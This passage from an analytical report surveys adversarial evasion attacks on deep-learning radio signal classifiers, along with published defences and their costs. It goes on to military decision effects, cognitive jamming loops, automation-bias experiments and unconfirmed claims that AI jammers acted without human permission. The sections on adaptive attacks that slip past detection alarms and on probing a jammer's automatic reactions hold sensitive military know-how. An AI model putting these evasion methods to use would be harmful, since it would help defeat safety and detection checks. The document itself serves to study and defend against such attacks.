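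A citation cannot show that a conversation was staged or that the model left out a call, and it helps only if someone follows it. Mednick and colleagues report that the profiles Israeli officers used showed when people called and who was on the line, but that officers had to take an extra step to hear the audio or see a translated transcript. In the Irish Examiner's *US-made AI empowers Israel’s warfare*, a longer version of the same investigation, Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli military, said that some people might be lazy and others afraid to contradict the machine.

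According to the NZ Herald, Israeli analysts could open the material behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from software or from people. One former senior official doubted that even the person who prepared the report always knew which it was.

Checking a translation also takes someone who knows the language. The Israeli military told the Associated Press that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated phone conversation used to identify a target. That rule may not cover the West Bank commanders who use Hebrew translations to choose whom to arrest. Three people told the Post that Unit 8200 had cut Arabic specialists as it hired engineers, which would leave fewer people to check the software's growing output.

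## Defences and what they cost

Analysts can check a doubtful translation by playing back the call, but they can't tell by listening whether a sender has altered a burst of QPSK. Most published defences against evasion attacks therefore work in the receiver's software, where they change how the network learns or add a step before or after it. Their results are more convincing when the researchers tested them against an attacker who knew about the defence.

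### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

One early defence added an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary signals should rebuild a perturbed signal badly, so the receiver raises an alarm when the input and output differ by more than a threshold. The designers tested this defence with attacks designed to fool the classifier without accounting for the autoencoder.

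Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024), in *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification*, repeated the test with an attacker who knew about both. While the classifier's label was right, each step of the attack pushed it towards a wrong one. Once the label was wrong, further steps reduced the rebuilding error until it fell below the alarm threshold. Accuracy fell to 10%, even with alarms counted as correct answers.

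In an adaptive attack, the attacker searches for a new perturbation against the whole protected system instead of the network alone. A defence that has not been tested this way may only have moved the weak spot. Testing against less informed attackers is a reasonable way to estimate everyday risk, but a military defence must also withstand attackers who have captured a receiver.

Adaptive tests can be too weak. Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the model's weakness, so a gradient attack fails where another method would succeed. A common warning sign is that the defence does better against attacks that ought to be stronger.

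### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches the network to classify perturbed signals correctly. With the symbols used earlier and N training windows, it solves:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L(f(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) ], subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input number

For each window, adversarial training first computes a perturbation, as an attacker would, to raise the current network's loss (the inner maximum). It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed window, as in ordinary training (the outer minimum). Each update changes the network, so the old perturbations no longer fit and the software must compute new ones. With a seven-step attack, each update takes about eight passes through the network instead of one.

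Maroto, Bovet and Frossard tried this in *SafeAMC* (2021), with funding from armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency. They used a version of CNN2 and the deeper ResNet on the 24 modulations of RadioML 2018.01A. Their 20-step attack targeted the defended network directly, so the test was adaptive. The table gives accuracy without an attack and at three signal-to-perturbation ratios.

| Network | Perturbations in training | No attack | 25 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB |
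|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN2 | None | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| CNN2 | 20 dB | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| CNN2 | 15 dB | 32.4% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| ResNet | None | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| ResNet | 20 dB | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
| ResNet | 15 dB | 31.2% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

At 20 dB, training with 20 dB perturbations nearly doubled ResNet's accuracy under attack but lowered its accuracy on clean signals by 24.7 percentage points. The defended ResNet would label more signals correctly overall only if the enemy altered at least 63% of them, compared with 29% for CNN2. Few receivers pick up mostly altered signals, but an owner might still accept the loss if the altered signals mattered far more than the rest.

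The defence also helps less in conditions closer to real use. When Maroto and colleagues added channel noise after the perturbation, the ordinary ResNet's accuracy recovered to 25.1% at 20 dB, while the defended network's hardly changed, at 32.8%. Noise disrupts the fragile perturbations that fool an ordinary network, so the defence adds less protection.

After adversarial training on the smaller 2016 dataset, CNN2 could no longer distinguish 16-QAM from 64-QAM. The researchers believe a perturbation 20 dB below the signal can turn one into the other, in which case no defence could separate them better than chance. The geometry suggests this is only part of the reason, because moving every 16-QAM point onto its nearest 64-QAM neighbour takes a perturbation about 14 dB below the signal, four times the power they allowed. Noise and short windows probably also contributed.

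The most encouraging result is that adversarial training changed what the network learned. Perturbations meant to make signals look more like BPSK moved the constellation points in seemingly random directions when computed for an ordinary network, but towards BPSK's two real positions when computed for the adversarially trained one. An attacker then has to make the signal physically resemble another modulation, which is harder to do without damaging the message.

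### The two-step scheme and its 50% gain

Adversarial training works best against perturbations of roughly the strength used in training. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, found that a mismatch could make the classifier CNN2 perform worse than it would with no defence. In their remedy, which the US Army Research Office helped to fund, one network estimates the perturbation's strength from four levels, including none, then passes the signal to a version of CNN2 trained for that level. The estimator chose the right level 72% of the time, and most of its mistakes were off by one level.

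The paper claims an accuracy gain of up to 50%, but is inconsistent about the baseline. Its introduction gives a gain of 30 to 50% over conventional adversarial training, but its results compare the two-step scheme with an undefended CNN2. Under the strongest perturbation, the scheme scored about 60% and the undefended CNN2 about 10%, so the gain is about 50 percentage points over no defence.

The researchers say the attacker has perfect knowledge of the defender, but the perturbations appear to come from the original network, before the defence was added. An adaptive attacker would target the estimator and the retrained classifiers together. Changing the attack method removed most of the benefit. A scheme trained on the fast gradient sign method gained only 8 points against DeepFool, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Training on DeepFool itself raised accuracy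 to 57% with strong signals.

### Ensembles and frequency inputs

*A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* describes a receiver that combines networks of several designs, some trained on I/Q samples and others on the signal's frequency components. It reports that perturbations made for one type of input did not transfer directly to the other. An outside attacker who builds a surrogate for one network may therefore fool only part of the ensemble.

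The ensemble was designed to resist black-box attackers, and someone who knew its make-up could attack it more easily. The Fourier transform, which converts samples into frequencies, is a fixed and reversible calculation. It rearranges a perturbation without removing any of it, so an attacker can compute gradients through the transform and attack the ensemble's combined score.

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler built a six-network version of the ensemble and tested it on eleven modulations with their weakest perturbation. With strong signals it scored nearly 50%, compared with more than 60% for their two-step scheme, though the ensemble did better at signal-to-noise ratios between −10 and 5 dB. Above −8 dB, their convolutional network that used frequencies was less accurate than the one that used I/Q data. The original ensemble may have done better because it had to distinguish only four modulations,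 none of them AM.

### Denoising before classification

Another defence is meant to remove the perturbation before the receiver classifies the signal. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler used an autoencoder for this. With strong signals, it raised accuracy to 50% against their weakest perturbation. As the perturbation grew, accuracy fell to nearly 10%.

A later version is more elaborate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, adapted a recent image generator. In training, software mixes a clean signal x with random noise n:

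xₜ = t × x + (1 − t) × n

The mixture ranges from pure noise at t = 0 to the clean signal x at t = 1. The denoising network learns to recover x from mixtures at every t, and its training requires no examples of attacks. In use, the receiver treats each incoming signal as a mixture at a fixed t, runs the network once and classifies the result.

The value of t determines how much the network removes. At 0.70, the network damaged clean signals so badly that the classifier got only 37.7% right. At 0.90, clean accuracy was 80.4%, but more of the perturbation from the strongest gradient attacks remained. The researchers chose 0.85, which gave 70.0% clean accuracy. They tested all 24 modulations at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB.

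| Attack | Accuracy, weakest setting | Accuracy, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 42.3% | 37.1% |
| Momentum method, designed to transfer well | 34.6% | 22.8% |
| AutoAttack, a set of four attacks | 46.7% | 37.8% |
| DeepFool | 62.2% | 60.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner, which also seeks the smallest perturbation | 63.7% | 61.3% |
| NES, which estimates gradients from the model's answers | 66.2% | 43.0% |

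The paper reports denoising's gains over adversarial training in relative terms, which makes some sound larger than they are. The 10.20% improvement on clean signals is a rise from about 63.5% to 70.0%, and the minimum gain of 4.09% against the momentum method is about one percentage point. The advantage was much greater against DeepFool at its strongest setting, where adversarial training scored 30.2%, half denoising's score.

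The paper describes no attacker who computes a perturbation through the denoiser, and the detailed results suggest that the attacks targeted the classifier alone. At t = 0.70, signals under the weakest projected gradient attack scored 39.0%, slightly better than clean ones, although an attack on the complete system should not improve its score. AutoAttack, which contains improved forms of projected gradient descent, did less damage than the ordinary form at the chosen setting. The most damaging attack was the one designed to transfer to other models. These results would be expected if the denoiser had weakened perturbations made for the classifier alone. The denoiser is a neural network, so an informed attacker could compute gradients through it, as the attacker did with the autoencoder. Until someone tests this, the figures are better evidence of protection against an outsider than against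 an enemy with a captured receiver.

### Rejecting suspicious signals

A classifier that can reject a signal doesn't have to assign every signal to a class on a fixed list. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues built such a system around CNN2 in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024, first published in a journal in 2021). The effect of a tiny adversarial perturbation grows as it passes through the network's layers, whereas random noise of the same power has much less effect. The researchers therefore fed the last hidden layer's outputs to a support vector machine, which scores each modulation. If no score reaches a threshold, the receiver rejects the signal.

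They also made CNN2 less confident by adding noise to its training signals and softening the labels, so that the correct modulation had a target score of about 0.91 instead of 1 and the other ten shared the rest. They set the threshold so that the system rejected 10% of the clean signals it would otherwise classify correctly.

The attacker knew how the defence worked and had to produce a wrong label whose score passed the threshold. At a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 20 dB, the defended system either labelled correctly or rejected 54% of 8PSK signals, compared with 1% for plain CNN2. This share rose from 2% to 31% for QPSK, but only from 64% to 66% for BPSK. At 10 dB, the defended system's share was only 2% for QPSK and 7% for BPSK. These attacks took a single step, so a many-step attack would probably do more damage.

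The same group's hybrid defence dealt with that objection. It keeps the rejection step but replaces the added noise with a gentler form of adversarial training, which sets a separate perturbation limit for each signal. The limit stops growing once the attack succeeds, so signals that are already hard to classify distort the network less. The researchers used projected gradient descent to attack the network and the support vector machine together. At 20 dB, the hybrid was about 12 percentage points more accurate than the older rejection system and about 30 points more accurate than an adversarially retrained network.

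They report 78.7% accuracy on clean signals with the defence, compared with 74.5% for the undefended network. This looks better than the SafeAMC result, but the test used 1,000 signals at a single signal-to-noise ratio, 10 dB, and the system rejected 10% of clean signals. If the 78.7% covers only the accepted signals, about 71% of all clean signals were labelled correctly.

### What a rejection tells a listener

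In all these rejection results, a refused label counts as a success. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues justify this with a military case similar to the command vehicle. The listener still learns from a rejection that someone transmitted and that the label is unreliable, so analysts don't waste effort on the wrong demodulator.

Whether a rejection counts as a success depends on what the crew wanted. If they hoped to pass as a civilian data link, a rejection spoils the disguise and may draw attention to them. If they only wanted to keep the listener from reading the message, a rejection serves them almost as well as a wrong label. The listener can time the burst and take a bearing on it without a label, so the main thing it gains from the rejection is a warning.

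The warning is much less useful if most rejected signals are clean. Suppose a receiver picks up 50,000 bursts a day, of which 50 are disguised. A system that rejects 10% of clean bursts and half of the disguised ones sends analysts about 5,000 clean bursts and 25 disguised ones, so only about one in 200 of the bursts they receive is disguised. An enemy could make this worse by sending odd but harmless signals. A higher false-alarm rate is easier to tolerate if another automatic check screens rejected signals before they reach a person.

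### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

A better attack can overturn any of the test results above. Randomised smoothing is different because it comes with a mathematical proof. The receiver makes many copies of a window, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common label. Suppose a share p of all possible noisy copies, more than half, would receive that label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no perturbation with ‖δ‖ below R can then change the answer:

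R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each input number. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, which is 2.33 for p = 0.99.

The guarantee is modest in radio terms. For a window of 128 I/Q samples with an average power of 1, adding noise 10 dB weaker than the signal gives a σ of 0.22. If 99% of noisy copies receive the same label, R is 0.52, which covers perturbations at least 27 dB below the signal. Most of the attacks in the studies above are only 10 to 20 dB below the signal. To cover perturbations at 20 dB, the added noise would need about half the signal's power, and the classifier would still have to give 99% of the copies the same label. Longer windows weaken the guarantee unless the classifier becomes more consistent. With 1,024 samples, the same R covers only perturbations at least 36 dB below the signal.

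The receiver can only estimate p from a sample. Establishing with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99 takes about 690 noisy copies that all receive the same label. The guarantee also covers only whether the label is stable, and a stable label can still be wrong.

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler doubt that certified defences such as smoothing will be of much practical use in radio, because a defender cannot set a meaningful limit on the attacker's perturbation. This objection is especially strong when a sender disguises its own transmission. For example, the filter that Restuccia and colleagues proposed could change the samples by far more than R while still letting a friendly receiver read the message.

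### Models that adapt during use

In *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025) used meta-learning to train a network to adjust to changes in both attacks and the receiver's operating conditions. They combined five attack methods with eleven surrogate networks and used 50 of the 55 combinations as separate training tasks. In each task, a copy of the network learns from some perturbed signals. The software then changes the original network's starting parameters so that a copy trained in this way would do better on further signals from the same task.

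Training used the 2016 RadioML data, and testing used seven modulations that also appear in the 2018 data, under the five remaining attack combinations. An untrained network was wrong 85.7% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among seven labels. Ordinary training reduced the error rate to 79.6%, adversarial training to 66.0% and meta-learning to 53.6%. With ten labelled signals per modulation from the 2018 data, plus unlabelled ones, the error rate fell to 39.1%.

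The method also needed five labelled signals per modulation to match the accuracy that adversarial training reached with 15, and it adapted in 0.46 seconds rather than 1.75. Preparing it beforehand took about 610 seconds of computation, compared with 420 for adversarial training.

The test attacks were less new than the paper's word "unseen" suggests, because every attack method also appeared in training. Each method belongs to eleven combinations, and the researchers held back only five combinations. All the perturbations came from surrogates, and the researchers did not test an attacker who knew the adapted network.

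An intelligence service would also struggle to get the labels. Owfi and colleagues expect them to come from pilot signals, which are known sequences sent by a cooperating transmitter. An enemy will not cooperate, so analysts would have to label the signals themselves. Learning from the live band also lets the enemy supply some of the training data, which exposes the receiver to the poisoning described earlier. The method also reuses the original training recordings while it adapts, so if a field device carried them, anyone who captured it would get them.

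### Checks outside the network

A sender controls its waveform but not the time the waveform takes to reach each receiver. Two receivers with synchronised clocks can compare their recordings and measure the difference in arrival time without knowing the modulation. If the command vehicle is one kilometre closer to one receiver than to the other, its burst arrives there 3.3 microseconds earlier, with or without a perturbation. Adding more receivers makes it possible to work out the vehicle's position. If a signal classified as a civilian data link moves along a forest track with a column of trucks, the classification is worth rechecking. This method locates a transmitter without identifying it, so it will not expose a decoy in a plausible place.

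Separate sites also make a cover attack harder, because the perturbation reaches each antenna with a different phase. A perturbation with a random phase fooled the toy classifier 21% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who aimed perfectly at one of three sites would fool at least two of them about 38% of the time and all three about 4%. A sender that alters its own signal avoids this problem, so three receivers that run the same model may all make the same mistake.

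Older signal-processing methods can run alongside the network with little extra computation. One test multiplies the phase of each symbol by four and averages the results. QPSK's four phases, 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°, all become 180° and reinforce one another, while the eight phases of 8PSK fall into two opposite groups and cancel. A perturbation that is 20 dB below the signal at every symbol shifts the phase by at most 6°, or 23° after multiplication, which leaves over 90% of the QPSK average. An attacker would have to shift some symbols forward and others back by 22.5° to cancel that average, which takes a perturbation about 8 dB below the signal. By comparison, undefended CNN2 classified only 2% of QPSK signals correctly at 20 dB.

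The phase test assumes that the receiver has already found the symbols and corrected for frequency drift, and strong signal reflections can make it unreliable. Maroto and colleagues note a similar limit in the maximum-likelihood method, which calculates how probable the received signal is under each modulation. It is the best possible classifier if the channel is known, but it rarely is, and the exact calculation is impractical. These methods are therefore more useful for checking a deep-learning classifier's results than for replacing it.

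Averaging, another old technique, could expose a universal perturbation that repeats every 128 samples. A quarter-second burst at a million samples a second contains about 1,950 repetitions. If the receiver corrects for drift and averages them, random message data shrink by about 33 dB while the repeated pattern keeps its strength. A perturbation that began 20 dB below the signal would then be 13 dB above the remaining signal. An attacker could vary the pattern to avoid detection, but would lose some of the convenience of precomputing it. None of the studies in this section tested this check.

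When the checks disagree, the receiver should show the contact as unknown, save the raw samples and withhold any automatic response to it. Withholding the response also denies the sender a clue about which version of its signal worked. Operators can then consult the threat library or analyse the signal by hand, provided they have kept up those skills.

### What a small field device can afford

Adversarial training suits small devices best because it adds no computation once the network is trained. The other defences add computation for every window, and the table lists this with the rest of their drawbacks.

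| Defence | Cost on clean signals | Work per window | Retraining | Did the test attacker know the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (SafeAMC) | ResNet falls from 60.8% to 36.1% | One network, as before | About eight passes per update | Yes |
| Two-step scheme | Less accurate between −10 and 10 dB | Two networks | One classifier for each perturbation strength | Apparently not |
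| Time-frequency ensemble | Depends on the modulations | Six networks in the 2024 test | All six | No |
| Denoising | 70.0% accuracy at the chosen setting | More than five times the classifier alone | 1.21 processor-hours, against 14.68 for adversarial training | Apparently not |
| Rejection | Refuses about 10% of clean signals | One network and a support vector machine | Both parts, plus a new threshold | Yes |
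| Randomised smoothing | Depends on the added noise | About 690 runs in the example above | Usually with added noise | The proof covers any attack within the limit |
| Meta-learning | No comparable figure | One network, plus occasional adaptation | Five to ten labelled signals per modulation | No |

Liu and colleagues found that the denoiser took little computation to train on a workstation graphics card, but a field device mainly has to run it. Judging by the layer sizes in their paper, the denoiser's attention layers alone need about four times as many multiplications as the entire classifier.

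A portable receiver that uses 10 watts to run one network would drain a 100 watt-hour battery in ten hours. If power use rises in proportion to computation, a denoiser like this would drain it in less than two hours, and six similar networks would drain it in 100 minutes. Smoothing every window with 690 copies would take almost 7 kilowatts. A device that couldn't draw more power would instead fall behind the incoming signal, because at a million samples a second a new 128-sample window arrives every 128 microseconds.

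Cross-checks between sites need little computation but require a data link. A quarter-second burst of 250,000 I/Q samples, with 16 bits each for I and Q, is 8 megabits. A 64-kilobit-per-second tactical radio link would take about two minutes to send it, and the transmission would reveal a previously silent receiver. A cable avoids this but ties the receiver to one place. Sending only the arrival time and bearing takes a fraction of a second, but the other site then cannot compare the waveforms.

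A receiver can save power by running two lightweight checks, a classifier and a phase test, on every signal and using heavier defences only when the two disagree. An attacker who can fool both checks at once would therefore bypass the heavier defences.

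## How a wrong classification becomes a wrong military decision

If a disguised signal gets past every check, the receiver mislabels it. The harm depends on what the label triggers. A wrong entry in an analyst's log may do no harm, while the same mistake in an aircraft's warning receiver can lead to the loss of the aircraft.

### What each mistake costs

A classifier can miss a threat, raise an alarm about something harmless, or mistake one emitter for another. The table compares these mistakes for three uses. Nominating a target means proposing something to attack.

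| Use | Missed threat | False alarm | Mistaken identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning an aircraft or ship | The crew does nothing and may be hit | The crew turns away, uses up decoys or fires at something harmless, and may ignore the next alarm | The crew picks the wrong countermeasure or fires on a friendly or civilian aircraft |
| Choosing a jamming response | The enemy radar keeps tracking | The jammer wastes power and reveals its position | The jamming has no effect on this radar, or disrupts a friendly or neutral one |
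| Nominating a target | An enemy unit survives and may attack later | A strike hits an empty position or civilians | A strike hits friendly troops, civilians or another country's forces |

A missile travelling at one kilometre a second covers 20 kilometres in 20 seconds, so the crew under attack must act on the first label they get. Designers of warning receivers therefore usually accept many false alarms to avoid missing a real threat. A strike can't be undone, but the target nomination before it can pass through several people over hours, which gives them time to find a mistake.

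Friendly fire can result from a slightly wrong label, or even a correct one. Russia and Ukraine both operate the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence system, so identifying an S-300 radar does not show which side is using it. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a returning British Tornado, killing both crew members. A British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system classified the jet by how it flew, not by its radio emissions, but operators of a signal classifier can face the same problem as the Patriot crew, who had a confident label and very little time to check it.

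Misidentifying a radar can also start or widen a conflict. A ship's captain who believes that a missile-guidance radar has locked on may fire first, and a neutral country whose radar is jammed may think an attack has begun. In December 2018 Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of aiming its fire-control radar at a Japanese patrol aircraft, which South Korea denied. The two governments, both allies of the United States, never agreed on what the aircraft had received. A third party could try to provoke such an incident between hostile countries by imitating one side's fire-control radar.

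### When most alerts are false

Suppose a receiver picks up 10,000 emitters in a day, of which 10 are hostile. Its classifier detects 99% of the hostile emitters and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. On average:

- real alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false alerts: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9
- share of alerts that are real: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

If a classifier correctly identifies 99% of hostile emitters and 99% of harmless ones, but only one emitter in 1,000 is hostile, about ten out of eleven alerts will be false. For every 1,000 emitters, it will wrongly flag about ten of the 999 harmless ones and will usually flag the hostile one.

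If enemy evasion attacks cut the detection rate to about 50%, the receiver produces 5 real alerts a day and still produces 99.9 false ones, so about 5% of alerts are real. The number of hostile emitters missed rises from one every ten days to five a day. The operators would probably not notice, because the total number of alerts falls only from about 110 a day to 105, and random variation alone would change it by about 10 from one day to the next.

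Flooding the receiver with decoys can also reduce the share of real alerts to about 5%. If the enemy's decoys double the false-alarm rate to 2%, the receiver gives 9.9 real alerts and about 200 false ones. It still detects nearly every hostile emitter, but analysts have about twice as many alerts to check. They therefore cannot tell from the share of real alerts alone which kind of attack is under way.

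Whether a 9% alert justifies a response depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, C_miss the cost of ignoring a real threat and C_false the cost of responding to a false one. If the response always works, responding is cheaper on average when:

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

If there is a 9% chance that a threat is real, acting on the alert is justified only when a miss would do at least ten times as much harm as a false alarm. At 5%, it would have to do at least twenty times as much. A short burst of jamming against a possible missile radar easily meets that condition, but a strike on the same evidence would not, even before considering the legal duties of those who order it.

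More evidence can change the probability that an alert is real. Suppose a second sensor confirms 90% of real threats and 5% of false alarms. If its errors are independent of the classifier's, an alert it confirms has a 64% chance of being real.

### The loop in cognitive electronic warfare

In cognitive electronic warfare, learned models recognise unfamiliar signals and choose or adapt the response. An older jammer looks up a radar in its library and uses the technique listed there. A cognitive jammer repeatedly senses the radar's pulses, classifies the radar or its current mode, transmits a response, observes the radar's reaction and adapts its next response.

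The jammer has no access to the enemy's radar screen, so it has to infer from the radar's transmissions whether the jamming worked. If the radar stops tracking and goes back to searching, the jamming has probably worked. But the enemy controls those transmissions and can use them to train the jammer on false feedback.

A toy jammer shows how. It keeps a score Q for each technique and uses whichever has the higher score. After each attempt, it updates the score:

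new Q = Q + 0.2 × (r − Q)

Here r is 1 if the technique seemed to work and 0 if it did not. Technique A starts with a score of 0.8 and technique B with 0.3. Technique A blinds the radar, but the radar's operators keep sending tracking pulses, so each attempt looks like a failure and multiplies A's score by 0.8. After five attempts, A's score is 0.26, which is lower than B's, and the jammer switches to B even though it is the worse technique.

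The enemy only had to keep up the pretence, and needed no perturbation or knowledge of the software. Replacing 0.2 with 0.05 would make the jammer continue unchanged through 20 apparent failures, but it would also adapt more slowly when a radar really had changed. A wrong label adds to the damage because the jammer records what it learns under the wrong radar and may repeat the mistake when it next encounters either radar.

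An enemy can also learn how a jammer classifies signals by using its automatic reactions as the oracle described earlier. Suppose a jammer reacts to radar pulses only when the interval between them is below a limit somewhere between 1,000 and 1,200 microseconds. Each test at the middle of the remaining range halves it, so ten tests find the limit to within 0.2 microseconds. A real classifier weighs many features at once, and noise would force the enemy to repeat tests, so mapping the classifier would take far longer. The jammer's owner can make these reactions less useful to the enemy by varying or delaying them, or by holding some back for war. Each of these measures can leave an aircraft less well protected in the meantime.

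The jammer's speed limits how many of its choices a person can check. If the loop takes a tenth of a second, an operator who needs five seconds to examine each choice could examine only one in fifty. Waiting for approval would often make the response useless, because many radars can change their waveform from one pulse to the next. People can instead set limits beforehand on frequencies, areas and techniques, and keep a switch that stops the jammer. This works as long as the limits cover the situation, which is hardest to ensure for the unfamiliar signals that cognitive systems are meant to handle.

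### Claims about jamming over Iran in 2026

After the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran in 2026, some press accounts suggested that jammers had acted on their own. In the most strongly worded, *The electronic warfare personnel who 'opened' the skies of Iran*, Ben Kimon (2026) writes that Israeli systems using artificial intelligence "took command of the cockpit in place of the pilot" and neutralised enemy radars. This Israeli news report also covers the earlier Operation Rising Lion.

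That sentence is the wording of the reporter, Ben Kimon, not a quotation from an official. Ben Kimon interviewed a lieutenant colonel who heads electronic warfare development at Israel's defence ministry. The officer said the systems' role was to open the skies for the air force and bring the crews home. The reporter's phrase may mean only that the equipment chose its own jamming techniques once the crew had switched it on, which self-protection jammers did long before deep learning.

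The Spectator describes an American "automated electromagnetic kill chain", a sequence that runs from finding a target to attacking it. It also says that electronic warfare aircraft attacked the radars protecting the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The automation could mean that software passes on target data faster while a person still approves the attack.

The official statement closest to these claims comes from General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. GovCIO Media's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances* quotes him as saying that space and cyber operations had disrupted Iran's communications and sensor networks. He did not mention artificial intelligence or automatic jamming in that statement. El Español's *A por el control del espectro electromagnético* (2026) describes US Growler aircraft with ALQ-99 jamming pods, whose design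 dates from the Vietnam War. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) said that artificial intelligence was helping to interpret satellite and electronic data. He described drones acting without human guidance after jamming cut their link, but did not describe jammers doing so.

The claim that AI-assisted jammers attacked Iranian radars without human permission is unconfirmed and has no known official or established source. Confirming it would require mission records or an official account of what the crews had authorised. A jammer that chooses each transmission itself acts without permission only if it attacks a radar outside the limits its crew set.

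### Experiments on automation bias

Even when a person has time to check a label, the check helps only if they are willing to disagree with the software. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on software more than its accuracy warrants, can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the software gave no alert (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice because it came from a machine. According to an article published by the CIA (2026), analysts under time pressure may accept AI-generated content uncritically, but this is an argument, not an experimental result.

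In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, drawn from an earlier survey in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

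In the easier trials with algorithmic advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. A statistical model estimated the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public when the advice was wrong. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and the public had scored only 52% in practice, little better than chance, compared with 77% for the cadets. However, the difference between the groups remained after the model adjusted for practice scores.

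The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser, human or machine, had been tested extensively (8.5% of trials) as when they were told it was still being tested (4.6%). Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible, but it could mislead operators whose classifier did well in testing and is now under attack.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion. The paper counts 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number expected if it includes every easier trial with algorithmic advice, even those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

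A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a replica of a real targeting-support system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and strong evidence of algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was widest when participants expected high collateral damage, and it disappeared when they received more detailed information. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

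This comparison measures which source people prefer, and participants who prefer human officers could still miss wrong recommendations from either source. People may also be more careful in an experiment than on a long shift. The paper quotes reports that many operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, and a reader's comment on Schneier on Security contrasts these reports with the result. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of such hasty checks were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If so, commanders who accept a low confidence level could cause wrong strikes even when every operator follows procedure carefully.

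In an Australian experiment, reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets 12 short films each and asked them to shoot only at people with clear hostile intent. Some films had correct labels imitating object-recognition software, some had incorrect ones and some had none. Neither kind of label had a statistically significant effect on the cadets' decisions. However, the researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and a sample of 81 could be too small to detect a moderate effect.

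These results are much less reassuring for signal intelligence than for soldiers who can look at a picture. The Australian cadets could see whether a man held a rifle or a camera, but an operator looking at a radar label has no comparable view of the emitter. Evasion attacks also often aim to prevent any alert, which can cause errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues could not test these errors because their participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

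### When automation lowers total error

A classifier's error rate means little unless it is compared with that of the process it would replace. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

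Even with a classifier under attack, analysts may find more hostile emitters than they would alone. Suppose they can examine 1,000 of the 10,000 emitters that the receiver picks up each day, ten of which are hostile. If they choose at random and make no mistakes, they find one hostile emitter on average. With the classifier, even after evasion has halved its detection rate, they can examine all 105 alerts and find five. Real analysts know which bands and places matter, so their disadvantage without the classifier would be smaller. The enemy would also disguise its most important emitters first, so the five that the classifier misses may matter more than the five it detects.

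Some experimental evidence suggests that AI can speed up analysis. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025), 29 German soldiers had 30 minutes to answer questions about a 2017 gas attack in Syria from 50 press articles. Fourteen had a language-model search tool with automatic summaries, and 15 had only a keyword search. The group with the language model scored over six points higher on a scale based on experts' answers, and its probability estimates were closer to the experts'. It gained most on short factual questions and showed no clear advantage on complex ones.

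The tool also gave wrong answers to both trick questions. One was which other nations had taken part in the US air strike that followed. The correct answer was none, but the tool always found a passage that seemed to fit. The sample was small, and one of the researchers worked for Aleph Alpha, an AI company. The articles contained conflicting accounts of the attack, but nobody had written them to fool this tool.

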